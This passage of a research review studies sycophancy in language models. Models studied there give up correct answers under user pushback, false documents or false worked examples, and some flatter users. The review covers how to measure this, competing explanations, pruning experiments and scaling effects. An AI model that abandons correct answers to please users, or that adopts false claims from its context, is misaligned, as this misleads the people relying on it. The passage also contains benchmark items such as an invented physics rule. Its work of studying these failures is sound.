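It is less certain that paraphrases persuade models more than distinct documents do. The average question had fewer than five documents on each side, so the models may have seen more paraphrases than distinct documents. Also, an OpenAI model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made them clearer than the original web pages. When the context already contained one document from each side, paraphrases lost much of their advantage, and for Llama-3.1-70B distinct documents were more persuasive.

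Naphade also measured shifts that don't change the answer, using the average absolute change in the probability of "yes". He reports a very small change for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.0074, which is close to the change in the model's average probability of "yes", from 0.681 to 0.688. If the reported figure is a difference between averages, shifts towards "yes" and towards "no" would cancel out, and the probabilities for individual answers could have changed much more.

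Asking models which document influenced them cannot replace these tests. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the one with the most influence. Llama-3.1-70B named that document for only 26% of questions.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to what a passage claims. According to *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changed one closed model's answers about as often as repeating the question unchanged. Without the repeat test, a researcher would have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect of the reordering.

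Qu and colleagues found that this background can be large. They showed models their own first answer and messages from six simulated peers. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers on average, ranging from 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B to 44.3% for Mistral-7B. Llama-3.1-8B changed 44.0% of its answers in that case, and 39.4% when three peers gave right answers and three gave wrong ones. A raw rate of about 40% would therefore not show whether Llama was responding to its peers' claims.

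A better approach is to measure the increase over a baseline. The harmful flip rate was 15.6% when peers disagreed among themselves and 62.9% when six peers all gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers raised the beneficial flip rate from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but they note that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder, which could also explain the gap. These rates are averages, and individual models varied widely. Unanimous wrong peers raised the harmful flip rate from 4.1% to 95.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 10.5% to 18.4% for Gemma-2-9B.

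In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) tried to remove unstable answers from the score afterwards. They gave models medical exam questions and a user's suggestion of a wrong option. The raw sycophancy score is the share of these suggestions that a model accepted on questions it had first answered correctly. They treated a change to a different wrong option as a sign of instability, because the user hadn't suggested it.

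Suppose a model is given 1,000 wrong suggestions on four-option questions. It accepts 200, for a raw score of 0.20, and switches to one of the two other wrong options 40 times. If random errors are spread evenly, each wrong option gets about 20, so about 20 of the 200 acceptances were probably random too. Subtracting them gives a score of 0.18.

The published formula removes more than this. With n options, it is

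C = (n − 1) / (n − 2) · unsuggested wrong answers / all changed answers

adjusted score = raw score − C / (n − 1)

with a minimum of zero. In the example, C is 3/2 × 40/240 = 0.25, and the adjusted score is 0.20 − 0.083 = 0.117. The correction is too large because C is a share of the 240 changed answers, while the raw score is a share of all 1,000 suggestions.

Using different denominators for the two parts of the adjusted score can change the conclusion. When the user claimed to be a medical expert, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had a raw score of 0.17 and an adjusted score of 0.00, which suggests that it didn't defer at all. Using the same denominator for both parts gives about 0.13. The adjustment also assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, but, as Christophe and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong options in medical exams reflect common misconceptions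 and attract more errors than others.

A control avoids this guesswork, but it has to be chosen carefully. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) compared several ways of introducing a wrong answer earlier in a conversation. The probability of that answer was 0.101 at the start, 0.265 after a neutral mention, and 0.404 after pressure from a user. The increase after a neutral mention was therefore more than half the increase after pressure. A similar control for false passages would include the wrong name without claiming that it answers the question.

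### Corrections and capitulations

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used a stricter control. They took a conversation in which a model had answered a question, added one line of pushback from the user, and asked for the answer again. Then they ran the same conversation with only that line deleted. The effect of the line is

effect = flip rate with the line − flip rate without it

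averaged over the questions. They ran about 760,000 such replays on eleven commercial models. The tests involved pushback from users rather than documents, but the same problems arise with retrieved passages.

A flip can be a correction, which is a problem for this measure. In part of the study, the models had to track two counters through many rounds of simple arithmetic and output whether one of them ended above or below a threshold. Each question had a definite answer, so Huang and Zhang could separate flips towards the correct answer from flips away from it.

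A single flip rate does not distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to pushback. When a user said they were fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than correct ones, and it often redid the calculation before changing its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers 17 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any work. In one case, Haiku had correctly answered "smaller", but after the pushback it said it would recalculate and then switched to "larger" without showing a calculation.

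The average also depends on how many uncertain questions a test contains. In another part of the study, on moral judgements, an opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points over all 240 cases, but by 91.7 points on the ten cases where its repeated answers were most divided. The same model would therefore look much steadier on a test of mostly easy questions than on a test of hard ones.

Wording can change the ranking of models. GPT-5-mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 when the user said they didn't think its answer was right. Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 points in the first case and 21.7 in the second. Across ten models, the rankings under the two wordings had almost no correlation. A ranking based on one style of false passage might depend just as much on that style.

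Finally, a model can drop its answer without adopting another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared emotional with simple pushback on a small Qwen model. When only changes to a wrong answer counted as flips, the odds of a flip under emotional pushback were 0.41 times those under simple pushback. When abandoning an answer without committing to another also counted, the ratio was 1.47. The second result could be chance (p = 0.079), but the broader count removed the clear difference found with the narrower one and may have reversed it.

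### What a report of a flip rate should state

Huang and Zhang recommend reporting the type of pushback, the answer format, the matched control, the results by confidence and the direction of the flips. Zhou and colleagues recommend stating how many questions each model knew. For tests with documents, a sound report should give:

- the number of questions, how many the model answered correctly closed-book, and whether one correct answer was enough to count as knowing;
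- harmful and beneficial flips separately, each with its own total, because a remedy that makes a model ignore every passage would eliminate both;
- what counts as a flip, and how many answers were the passage's claim, another wrong answer, or a hedge or refusal;
- who wrote the passages, how many there were, whether they repeated one another, and the exact instructions, since Zhou and colleagues found more harmful flips when the prompt told models to put documents first;
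- the flip rate in a matched control, and ideally the rate with accurate passages as well;
- results by closed-book confidence, with margins of error;
- a comparison on shared questions, if the report ranks models.

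## Is deference to documents a form of sycophancy?

A model that drops a correct answer after reading a false web page behaves much like one that drops it when a user disagrees, and researchers can measure both behaviours by how often the model changes its answer. If the two share a cause, training a model to be less sycophantic should also make it less deferential to documents, though it might then accept fewer true corrections. If they have separate causes, a developer could fix one without changing the other.

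### Two explanations

The older explanation is that models agree with users because training rewards approval. The argument has four steps.

1. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it on human preferences. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the preferred kind of response more likely.
2. People tend to prefer responses that agree with them, and the second model learns this preference too.
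3. The trained model therefore agrees with users too readily, even when they are wrong.
4. A document doesn't rate responses. Agreeing with one earns no approval, so this training shouldn't produce deference to documents.

The early evidence for the first three steps was mixed. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large models agreed with users' stated opinions before any preference training, and that such training neither increased nor removed the tendency, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) followed a 52-billion-parameter assistant through reinforcement learning. The assistant became more likely to change its answers to suit the user and to slant its feedback on users' work, but how often it repeated users' mistakes showed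 no clear trend. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defends the approval account (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Its first author, Itai Shapira, also led the main study opposing that account.

The fourth step is the weakest. People who rate responses may well prefer ones that match the documents supplied with the question. Training on their ratings could then teach a model to defer to documents, even though the approval comes from the raters.

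Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy and deference to documents are the same error. Their argument also has four steps.

1. A model's answer has to depend on its prompt as well as its stored knowledge, or the model couldn't use new information.
2. The model treats a claim in the prompt as evidence, and gives more weight to claims that seem better supported.
3. It often gives a claim more weight than the support justifies.
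4. A user's opinion is one such claim, so factual sycophancy is one case of a general failure.

These accounts predict different things. If models are seeking approval, a false claim should have the most influence when it comes from the user who will read the answer. If they are updating too much on whatever they read, the same claim should influence the answer whatever its source, though more when the source seems reliable, and it shouldn't matter who reads the answer.

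### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They kept the questions each model answered correctly and added a sentence supporting one wrong option. To make that option tempting, they chose the wrong answer that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated most likely.

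Then they changed only the source of the claim. In one version the user believed it, and in others it came from a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model itself had called. Every source changed some answers, and the credible ones changed far more than the user's own opinion. The tool was among the most influential, but for most models a user reporting the tool's result had nearly as much effect. The models apparently responded more to the kind of evidence than to how they received it.

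Shapira and colleagues also told the models that a source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models adopted its answer more often at each step up. Some of those switches may have been good reasoning. If a question has ten options, the most MMLU-Pro allows, and errors are spread evenly, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the source's answer by 2.25, 9 and 81 respectively. A model that favoured its own answer by 50 to 1 should then switch only for the 90% source. The real multipliers are probably lower, because errors cluster on tempting options like the ones used here. Adoption rates alone don't show whether the models trust each source by the right amount.

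In a further test, the user and a more credible source, a professor, each backed a different wrong answer in the same prompt. When the models abandoned their own answer, they adopted the professor's more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This is hard to explain if the deference is mainly sycophancy.

Other experiments have found a different order. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that process both images and text, and found that a bare statement of the wrong answer swayed them more than an appeal to authority did. Yao and colleagues found that small open models were influenced most by a sentence in which the user insisted on an answer, more than by any sentence attributed to a professor. Forceful wording can evidently outweigh a source's credentials, at least in some models. This counts against the idea that models weigh evidence carefully, but deferring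 to a bare statement with no named source doesn't look like an attempt to win the user's approval either.

### Hiding the answer from the user

A user is both a source of claims and the audience for the answer. To separate these roles, Shapira and colleagues told the model in some cases that the user would see its answer and could reply, and in others that only a private grader would see it. They always told it that its score depended only on factual correctness.

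The models might have ignored these instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the response. The researchers also added a game with two choices. One earned points only if the response reached the user, and the other earned a fixed number of points regardless. In some rounds, the first was worth 0.8 points and the second 0.4, so the better choice depended on who would receive the response.

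Hiding the answer made little difference. The user's false belief pulled the models towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions.

This is good evidence that models don't work out, case by case, whether agreement will please someone, but much weaker evidence that approval wasn't the original cause. If training rewarded agreement with sentences like "I think the answer is B" often enough, a model might learn to agree with them regardless of who was reading. Both conditions also ruled out any reward for approval, so changing the audience may have had little left to affect.

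### Removing 1,000 weights

Deference to documents and sycophancy may depend on different parts of a model even if they look alike. Shapira and colleagues therefore edited the weights of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to see whether damaging one behaviour would damage the other.

1. For each model, they collected 512 prompts in which a user's wrong suggestion, or a user's doubt, had made it give up a correct answer.
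2. They estimated how much less likely each sycophantic answer would become if they set a given weight w to zero. If ℓ is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, the estimate is −w · ∂ℓ/∂w. They averaged this over the 512 prompts.
3. They made the same estimate for 512 ordinary prompts, ignoring its sign, and protected the weights that mattered most to those.
4. Of the remaining weights, they set the 1,000 that contributed most to sycophancy to zero. That is about one weight in ten million.

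None of these prompts contained a claim from an outside source. On new questions with the same kinds of user pressure, the edit cut Llama's flip rate from 57.4% to 37.5% and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. The models kept most of their general ability, although Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.9% to 64.3%.

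The edit also made both models less responsive to reliable sources, including when those sources were right. The table gives the average gain in log-odds for an answer after someone asserts it. Correct assertions are for questions the model had first answered wrongly, and wrong assertions are for questions it had first answered correctly.

| Assertion in the prompt | Llama, original | Llama, edited | Qwen, original | Qwen, edited |
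|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Correct, from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Wrong, from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Wrong, from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

In Llama, the edit reduced the effect of a user's false claim by 35% and the effect of a reliable source's correction by 53%, so by this measure it did more harm than good. The result was better in Qwen, where the reductions were 42% and 25%. Deference to users and deference to reliable sources are linked in both models, but Qwen's result suggests that a remedy could weaken the first more than the second.

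Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using prompts in which reliable sources had changed the model's answer. Of the 1,000 weights they found, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. When they selected for sycophancy again with new examples, they recovered 85% and 70% of the original set, so the overlap between the two behaviours was a little under half the overlap between two sycophancy selections. Weights selected for recalling facts overlapped by only about 1%.

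Part of this overlap could come from simple repetition rather than weighing evidence. Many of the prompts name one option in a multiple-choice question, and the weights may help a model repeat whichever option it has just read. Yao and colleagues found that mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement.

Prompts that only cast doubt on the model's answer help to test this, because repeating the named option would make the model keep its answer. In Llama, the edit reduced the effect of doubts by 11% to 17%, compared with 35% to 53% for assertions, so repetition may explain much of Llama's result. In Qwen, the edit reduced the effect of doubts by 34% to 41%, about as much as for assertions, so the shared mechanism there seems to be broader.

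### Less sycophantic or just more stubborn

A model can get a low sycophancy score by judging claims well or by rarely changing its answer. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user and how often they adopted one from a credible source. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct.

Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. This difference alone doesn't show that Opus is more reliable, because Opus also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, while Sonnet adopted 98%. Among the small open models, too, those less responsive to users were less responsive to other sources.

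These averages combine true and false claims. If the two halves of the test count equally, Sonnet must have adopted at least 96% of the false claims from credible sources. Under the same assumption, Opus can have accepted at most 54% of the true ones, and that many only if it adopted none of the false ones. Shapira and colleagues report that Opus was less willing than Sonnet to make warranted corrections, but measuring how well it distinguished true claims from false ones would require a separate rate for each.

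Opus may also have been surer of its answers to begin with, which would make any claim move it less. To address this, the researchers changed one model at a time. They gave it instructions against sycophancy and, for the open models, also added a vector to the model's internal activity. These measures lowered the influence of users and credible sources together. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones, even though the instructions were about users and never mentioned documents.

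### Why other studies rank users and documents differently

Three other studies compare the influence of users and documents on models, with conflicting results. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, found that most models relied slightly more on documents. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, found that models favoured information from the user, a tendency the paper calls "authority bias". Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, found that expert evidence in the prompt often failed to stop a model from giving in to the user.

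The studies differ in what they had the user do.

| Study | What the user supplies | What the other source supplies | Stronger influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | An opinion on the answer | One sentence from a professor | Professor |
| Li, Chu and colleagues | An opinion on the answer | One sentence from "documents" | Documents, slightly |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | A whole passage, with a request to read it | A similar passage from a database | User |
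| Koneru and colleagues | An objection, with a request to comply | Extracts from an expert report | Often the user |

In the two studies where the user had more influence, the user's message was also a request. Li, Guo and colleagues had the user ask the model to read some paragraphs and answer a question, which a model could reasonably take as a request to answer from those paragraphs. The messages in Koneru and colleagues' study ended with "Please rate it accordingly". Language models learn to follow instructions, and these studies may count some of that compliance as trust in the user.

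#### The survey of 27 models

Li, Chu and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Before each question, they placed a correct or incorrect claim attributed to the user, to documents, or to both. For example, they wrote "The answer is bank, I assume" for the user and "The answer is bank, documents say" for documents. They used a regression to estimate how much each source affected the odds of a correct answer.

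Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The user's influence averaged about 0.9 times that of documents and ranged from 0.43 to 1.55 times. Post-training strengthened the preference for documents. In the Llama family the ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85, which turned a preference for users into one for documents, and in Qwen3 it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. If post-training mainly taught models to please users, we would expect the ratio to rise. Li, Chu and colleagues suggest that post-training may instead lead models to favour authoritative sources, which would fit with raters preferring answers that match the documents.

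Their ratio compares how much the two sources help when they are right, so it doesn't directly measure deference to false claims. Their other results do, and they also suggest that models defer more to documents than to users. In one comparison, models kept a correct answer 41% of the time when the user made a false claim, but only 31% of the time when the false claim came from documents.

The wording may also favour documents. On the everyday questions, users "assume", "suppose" or "reckon", while documents "state" or "note", so the user sounds less certain. When Li, Chu and colleagues replaced the bare answers with fuller claims that fitted the question, the ratio rose to 0.97 on one set and 0.99 on the other. The label "documents" seems to matter mostly when a model has little else to go on. A real retrieved passage has plenty of content, so this label may have less effect in a working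 RAG system. (They also found that training on mixed sources made two models more selective.)

#### The authority-bias study

Li, Guo and colleagues took passages from a reading test based on Wikipedia and made a false copy of each by replacing the answer with another name, date or number. They had a language model reword one of the two versions so that they differed in more than the answer. In the prompt, they presented one version as a database result and the other as part of the user's message, and told the model being tested to answer only from the text provided.

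The table shows the percentage of wrong answers when each source supplied the false passage.

| Model | Database passage first: user false | Database passage first: database false | User passage first: user false | User passage first: database false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 32.8 | 9.7 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| Gemma | 24.6 | 10.5 | 24.3 | 11.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 24.1 | 7.9 | 20.6 | 8.5 |
| Mistral | 19.8 | 2.5 | 15.5 | 4.1 |
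| Llama2-13B | 16.1 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 12.4 | 6.8 |

All six models made more mistakes when the user was wrong, but they still answered correctly at least two-thirds of the time. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that the order of the passages isn't a significant factor. That holds for most of the models, but not Vicuna, whose gap shrank from 23.1 points to 1.5 when the user's passage came first. In the original order, the user's passage came immediately before the question, which may have given it an advantage.

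These are old models. The closest the study comes to a newer one is Llama3-8B, which made errors on 6.1% of questions when the database was wrong and 21.5% when the user was wrong. The gap fell from 15.4 points to 5.3 when the researchers checked the conflicting statements by web search and told the model which source was more reliable. Information about reliability therefore weakened the preference for the user, much as Shapira and colleagues found.

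#### Expert evidence under pressure from a user

Koneru and colleagues gave 19 open models 770 claims from two US government reports on climate change. The models had to say how confident the reports' authors were in each claim, from "very high" to "low". The prompt contained the claim alone or with progressively more of the report. In some versions the user then argued for a rating at the far end of the scale.

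In one version, the user said that several researchers considered the evidence weak. This statement reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.9% to 4.3% when the prompt included no supporting text. The next table shows how accuracy under the same pressure changed as the prompt included more of the report.

| Model | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps too | With the authors' confidence too |
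|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |

Evidence helped the first two models and hurt the others until the prompt included the authors' account of their confidence. That account uses the same terms as the answer options, so it should nearly determine the correct rating. All four models still gave the wrong rating in more than 40% of cases, although some of those errors may have been unrelated to the user.

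The research gaps probably did harm because they seemed to support the user. A list of what scientists don't yet know is some reason to be less confident, which is what the user was arguing for. The user was also passing on the views of several researchers, which is both a claim from a credible source and social pressure. The result therefore doesn't clearly support either account, but it shows that adding good documents doesn't reliably prevent sycophancy.

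### Objections to each account

The approval account does not easily explain why models defer more to professors and tools than to users. It also does not easily explain why models defer to claims in the prompt before post-training, while giving in to a bare objection mostly appears afterward, as Yao and colleagues found. Its defenders can reply that approval training changes how much weight models give each source, even if it didn't create the tendency to use what is in the prompt.

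Shapira and colleagues found that users influenced models more than neutral third parties did, which is one difficulty for the updating account. Models moved more when the user said "I think the answer is B" than when the user reported a friend's opinion. This might be social deference to the user. But the friend's opinion may also be weaker evidence, because a user who reports it hasn't endorsed it, and asking the question anyway suggests some doubt.

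The effect of a user's wish is harder to explain on this account, because "I'd be pleased if you said B" gives no reason to think that B is true. In the tests on the unedited open models, such wishes produced wrong answers 57.7% of the time in Llama and 73.6% in Qwen, at least as often as ordinary suggestions and doubts did. Removing the 1,000 weights reduced this effect too, so those weights can't be involved only in weighing evidence. Some of the wishes were close to instructions ("Please let it be B"), so obedience may again be part of the explanation.

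Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, offer more direct support for a social cause. They found features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B that mark a text as addressed to someone, such as features that respond to the chat format or to "I" in place of "my friend". In the chat versions, strengthening these features generally increased sycophancy and weakening them reduced it. The effect was significant and in the expected direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for Gemma and 54 of 60 for Llama. In the versions without post-training, the counts were 0 of 32 for Gemma and 4 of 32 for Llama.

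Weakening the features reduced Llama's rate of abandoning correct answers from 72.1% to 67.0% at best, but halved its score for validating users in stories about personal conflicts, from 0.50 to 0.25. Having someone to address therefore seems to matter a good deal for social sycophancy but little for factual sycophancy.

The pruning experiment found the reverse pattern, in which the weights that affected factual sycophancy had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or excessive validation of users. Average positivity in feedback rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. Shapira and colleagues accept that their account may cover only factual sycophancy. Approval could still be the main cause of flattery, which often involves no factual claim to update on.

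### How far the word "sycophancy" fits

Deference to documents is sycophancy only in a loose sense. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: a cue from the user that invites agreement, a response that moves towards it, and a loss of independent judgement or proper correction. Deference to a retrieved page can meet the last condition, but a user who has expressed no view has given the model nothing to agree with. Li, Guo and colleagues avoid the word even when the model trusts a passage the user supplied, because their user only wants an accurate answer.

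Even when applied only to responses to users, "sycophancy" covers behaviours that don't always occur together. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on a benchmark of factual agreement, but the least on a benchmark of social sycophancy. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) describes work by Guo and colleagues that divides conformity into a sycophantic part and a part due to uncertainty, so a model that conforms may be uncertain of its answer rather than sycophantic.

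*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) defines sycophancy more broadly. It counts a model as sycophantic if pressure changes its answer or if its answer stays the same when the evidence changes, so a model that ignores every document is sycophantic. It also treats an assertion of authority as pressure that should not affect the answer, while Shapira and colleagues treat an expert's word as evidence that should sometimes change it.

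It is clearer to give the two faults separate names. CoPE-Bench, a test from *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), combines user pressure with supplied context and scores sycophancy and stubbornness separately. It counts a model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer when the context supports another. But the context is deliberately false, so a model can lose marks for keeping a true answer, as it can in FaithEval's science test.

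Deference to documents and sycophancy overlap when a user pastes in an article and says they agree with it. If the model repeats an error from the article, it may be deferring to the text, to the user, or to both. Running the same prompt without the user's endorsement would show how much the endorsement contributes to the error.

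## The effect of model size and training stage

A larger language model could resist false context better or worse than a smaller one. It has usually stored more facts and is more confident in them, which should make it harder for a false sentence to change its answer. But it is also better at picking up patterns from its prompt, including false ones. Training stage matters too. A *base model* has only been through the initial stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word. *Post-training*, which covers all later training, changes how confident a model is in its answers and how it responds to a claim.

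Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on facts such as capitals, authors and company founders. Without context, larger models answered more questions correctly, with the share rising from 13% to 53% across the Pythia family (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and from 28% to 64% across the Qwen3 base models (0.6 to 14 billion). Larger models also gave their stored answer more often when a false statement came before the question. The rank correlation between size and how often they did so was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the larger of two models always does so more often.

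Part of the effect of size is trivial, because a small model can't stick to an answer it never learned. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test. For authors and founders, the correlation with size was 0.81. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got capitals and official languages right at least 85% of the time, and for these the correlation was only 0.48 and 0.43, respectively.

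The wording of the prompt also mattered. Replacing a plain question about a country's capital with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed by 95 percentage points the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave its stored answer. A size trend measured with one wording may therefore not hold for another.

### Contextual entrainment

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the term *contextual entrainment* for a model's tendency to favour a word simply because it has appeared in the prompt. With no context, Llama-3.1-8B correctly completes "Greece is located on the continent of". Adding a true sentence about Japan being in Asia, or just the word "Asia", before this prompt makes the model more likely to answer "Asia".

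Even random words unrelated to the question became more likely outputs after appearing in the prompt. Such a word typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and one mention could multiply that by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so entrainment isn't purely mechanical. Entrainment can also help, as when Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but switched to "Spanish" when the prompt included a sentence about the language of Russia.

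Niu and colleagues traced the effect to between 3% and 10% of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they switched these heads off, the models answered much as they did without the context.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how entrainment changes with size in *Better and Worse with Scale*. They used the change in a word's logit, which is the model's raw score for a token before it converts scores into probabilities:

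boost = logit with the context − logit without it

Adding 1 to a word's logit multiplies its odds against any other word by about 2.7. They computed the boost for the misleading word in seven Cerebras-GPT base models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and fitted a power law,

E(N) = a · N^b

where E is the boost, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. If b is negative, the boost shrinks as models grow.

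| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | Boost at 111 million | Boost at 13 billion | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 |
| True and related: "The capital of France is Paris." | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 |
| True but unrelated: "Dolphins are mammals." | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 |
| Random word: "Telescope." | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 |

With these exponents, doubling a model's size cuts the boost from a false statement by about 20% and raises the boost from a random word by about 16%. In the Pythia family, the exponents had the same signs, ranging from −0.258 for false statements to +0.156 for random words.

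Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying from the prompt and at filtering out claims that conflict with stored knowledge. A random word is not a claim, so only copying applies to it. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not look inside the models to test it.

Despite the larger boost from random words, the largest model still favoured the correct answer over the random word by an average of 8.24 logits after the word had appeared, compared with 5.54 in the smallest model. The lead was greater in the largest model because it had preferred the correct answer much more strongly to begin with. False statements were more harmful. After a false statement, the smallest model favoured the false answer by an average of 5.53 logits, and only the 13-billion-parameter model favoured the correct one, by 1.03.

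These averages cover all the questions, not just those a model could answer unaided, so they are not harmful flip rates. Before reading a false statement, the smallest model preferred the correct answer by only 0.97 logits on average and the largest by 2.10, so there must have been many questions that a model already got wrong.

### False rules taught by example

In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught models false rules through worked examples, which give a model more to learn from than a single false sentence. Their test, FakeContext-Bench, has 3,500 questions in seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. The questions are based on 700 false theories. Of these, 200 are pseudoscience from the internet, and the researchers invented the other 500 in the same style.

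In one example, a user presents a personal theory that every moving object has a "motion force" equal to its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time taken. Three worked examples apply this rule. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The user's rule gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons, but the correct formula gives 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

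The main score is the Reality Rate,

Reality Rate = real answers / (real answers + false-rule answers)

which leaves out answers that match neither.

From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B, both base models, the score on a standard test of learning from examples rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, while the Reality Rate, a measure of how well a model rejects false rules, fell from 27.58% to 24.12%. Li, Liu and colleagues call this an overall inverse-scaling trend, but the Reality Rate was 27.66% at 4 billion parameters and 27.51% at 8 billion, so nearly all of the drop occurred between the 8-billion and 14-billion models. A safer conclusion is that the largest model was no better at rejecting false rules than the smallest, despite being 23 times larger.

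Most current commercial and open models did better, though only one gave the real answer more often than the false one.

| Model | Reality Rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.08% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.78% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 42.39% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.56% |

These models differ in many ways besides size, so the ranking is little evidence about the effect of scale. The automatic scoring may also have understated the rates slightly. In a check of 100 responses that mentioned both answers, it matched the human graders on all 43 that settled on the false rule, but on only 47 of the 54 that settled on the real answer.

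The worked examples caused most of the drop in Reality Rate. Removing them raised the rate for the Qwen3 base models by an average of 29.83 points, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 7.53. Removing both raised it by 43.82 points, to roughly 70%, so about three in ten of the counted answers still matched the false rule when the prompt did not contain it. Small models seem to make some of these mistakes without being misled by the prompt, so not all answers that match the false rule are due to deference.

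A base model's answer of 24 newtons doesn't show that it believes in motion force. The model is trained only to continue text, and after three answers worked out with one formula, a fourth from the same formula is a likely continuation. The same answer from a post-trained model is stronger evidence of the belief, because developers train these models to answer the question, which asks for the actual force.

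Some fine-tuning methods make the problem worse. MetaICL trains a model to infer many tasks from examples. Symbol tuning replaces meaningful labels, such as "positive", with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to rely on the examples. Li, Liu and colleagues applied each method to four base models and measured the Reality Rate again.

| Model | Base | After MetaICL | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
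| Qwen3-4B | 27.66% | 22.89% | 26.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.51% | 24.26% | 9.77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.12% | 22.32% | 8.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.50% | 4.28% | 20.25% |

All eight fine-tuned models got better at learning from examples but worse at rejecting false rules. The size of the decline varied widely, and the method that hurt Llama most was not the one that hurt the larger Qwen models most. The models seem to have declined because every example in this training was one they should follow. Adding examples of rules that did not apply to the question raised the Reality Rate above the base model's in three of the four models.

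### Margin and push

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 versions of open models, from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on questions with one correct and one plausible wrong option. To avoid the problem of missing knowledge, they kept a question only if the model preferred the correct option under a neutral prompt and could also produce the answer without seeing the options. The model had to produce the answer in at least one of 20 attempts, and the median was 19 successes.

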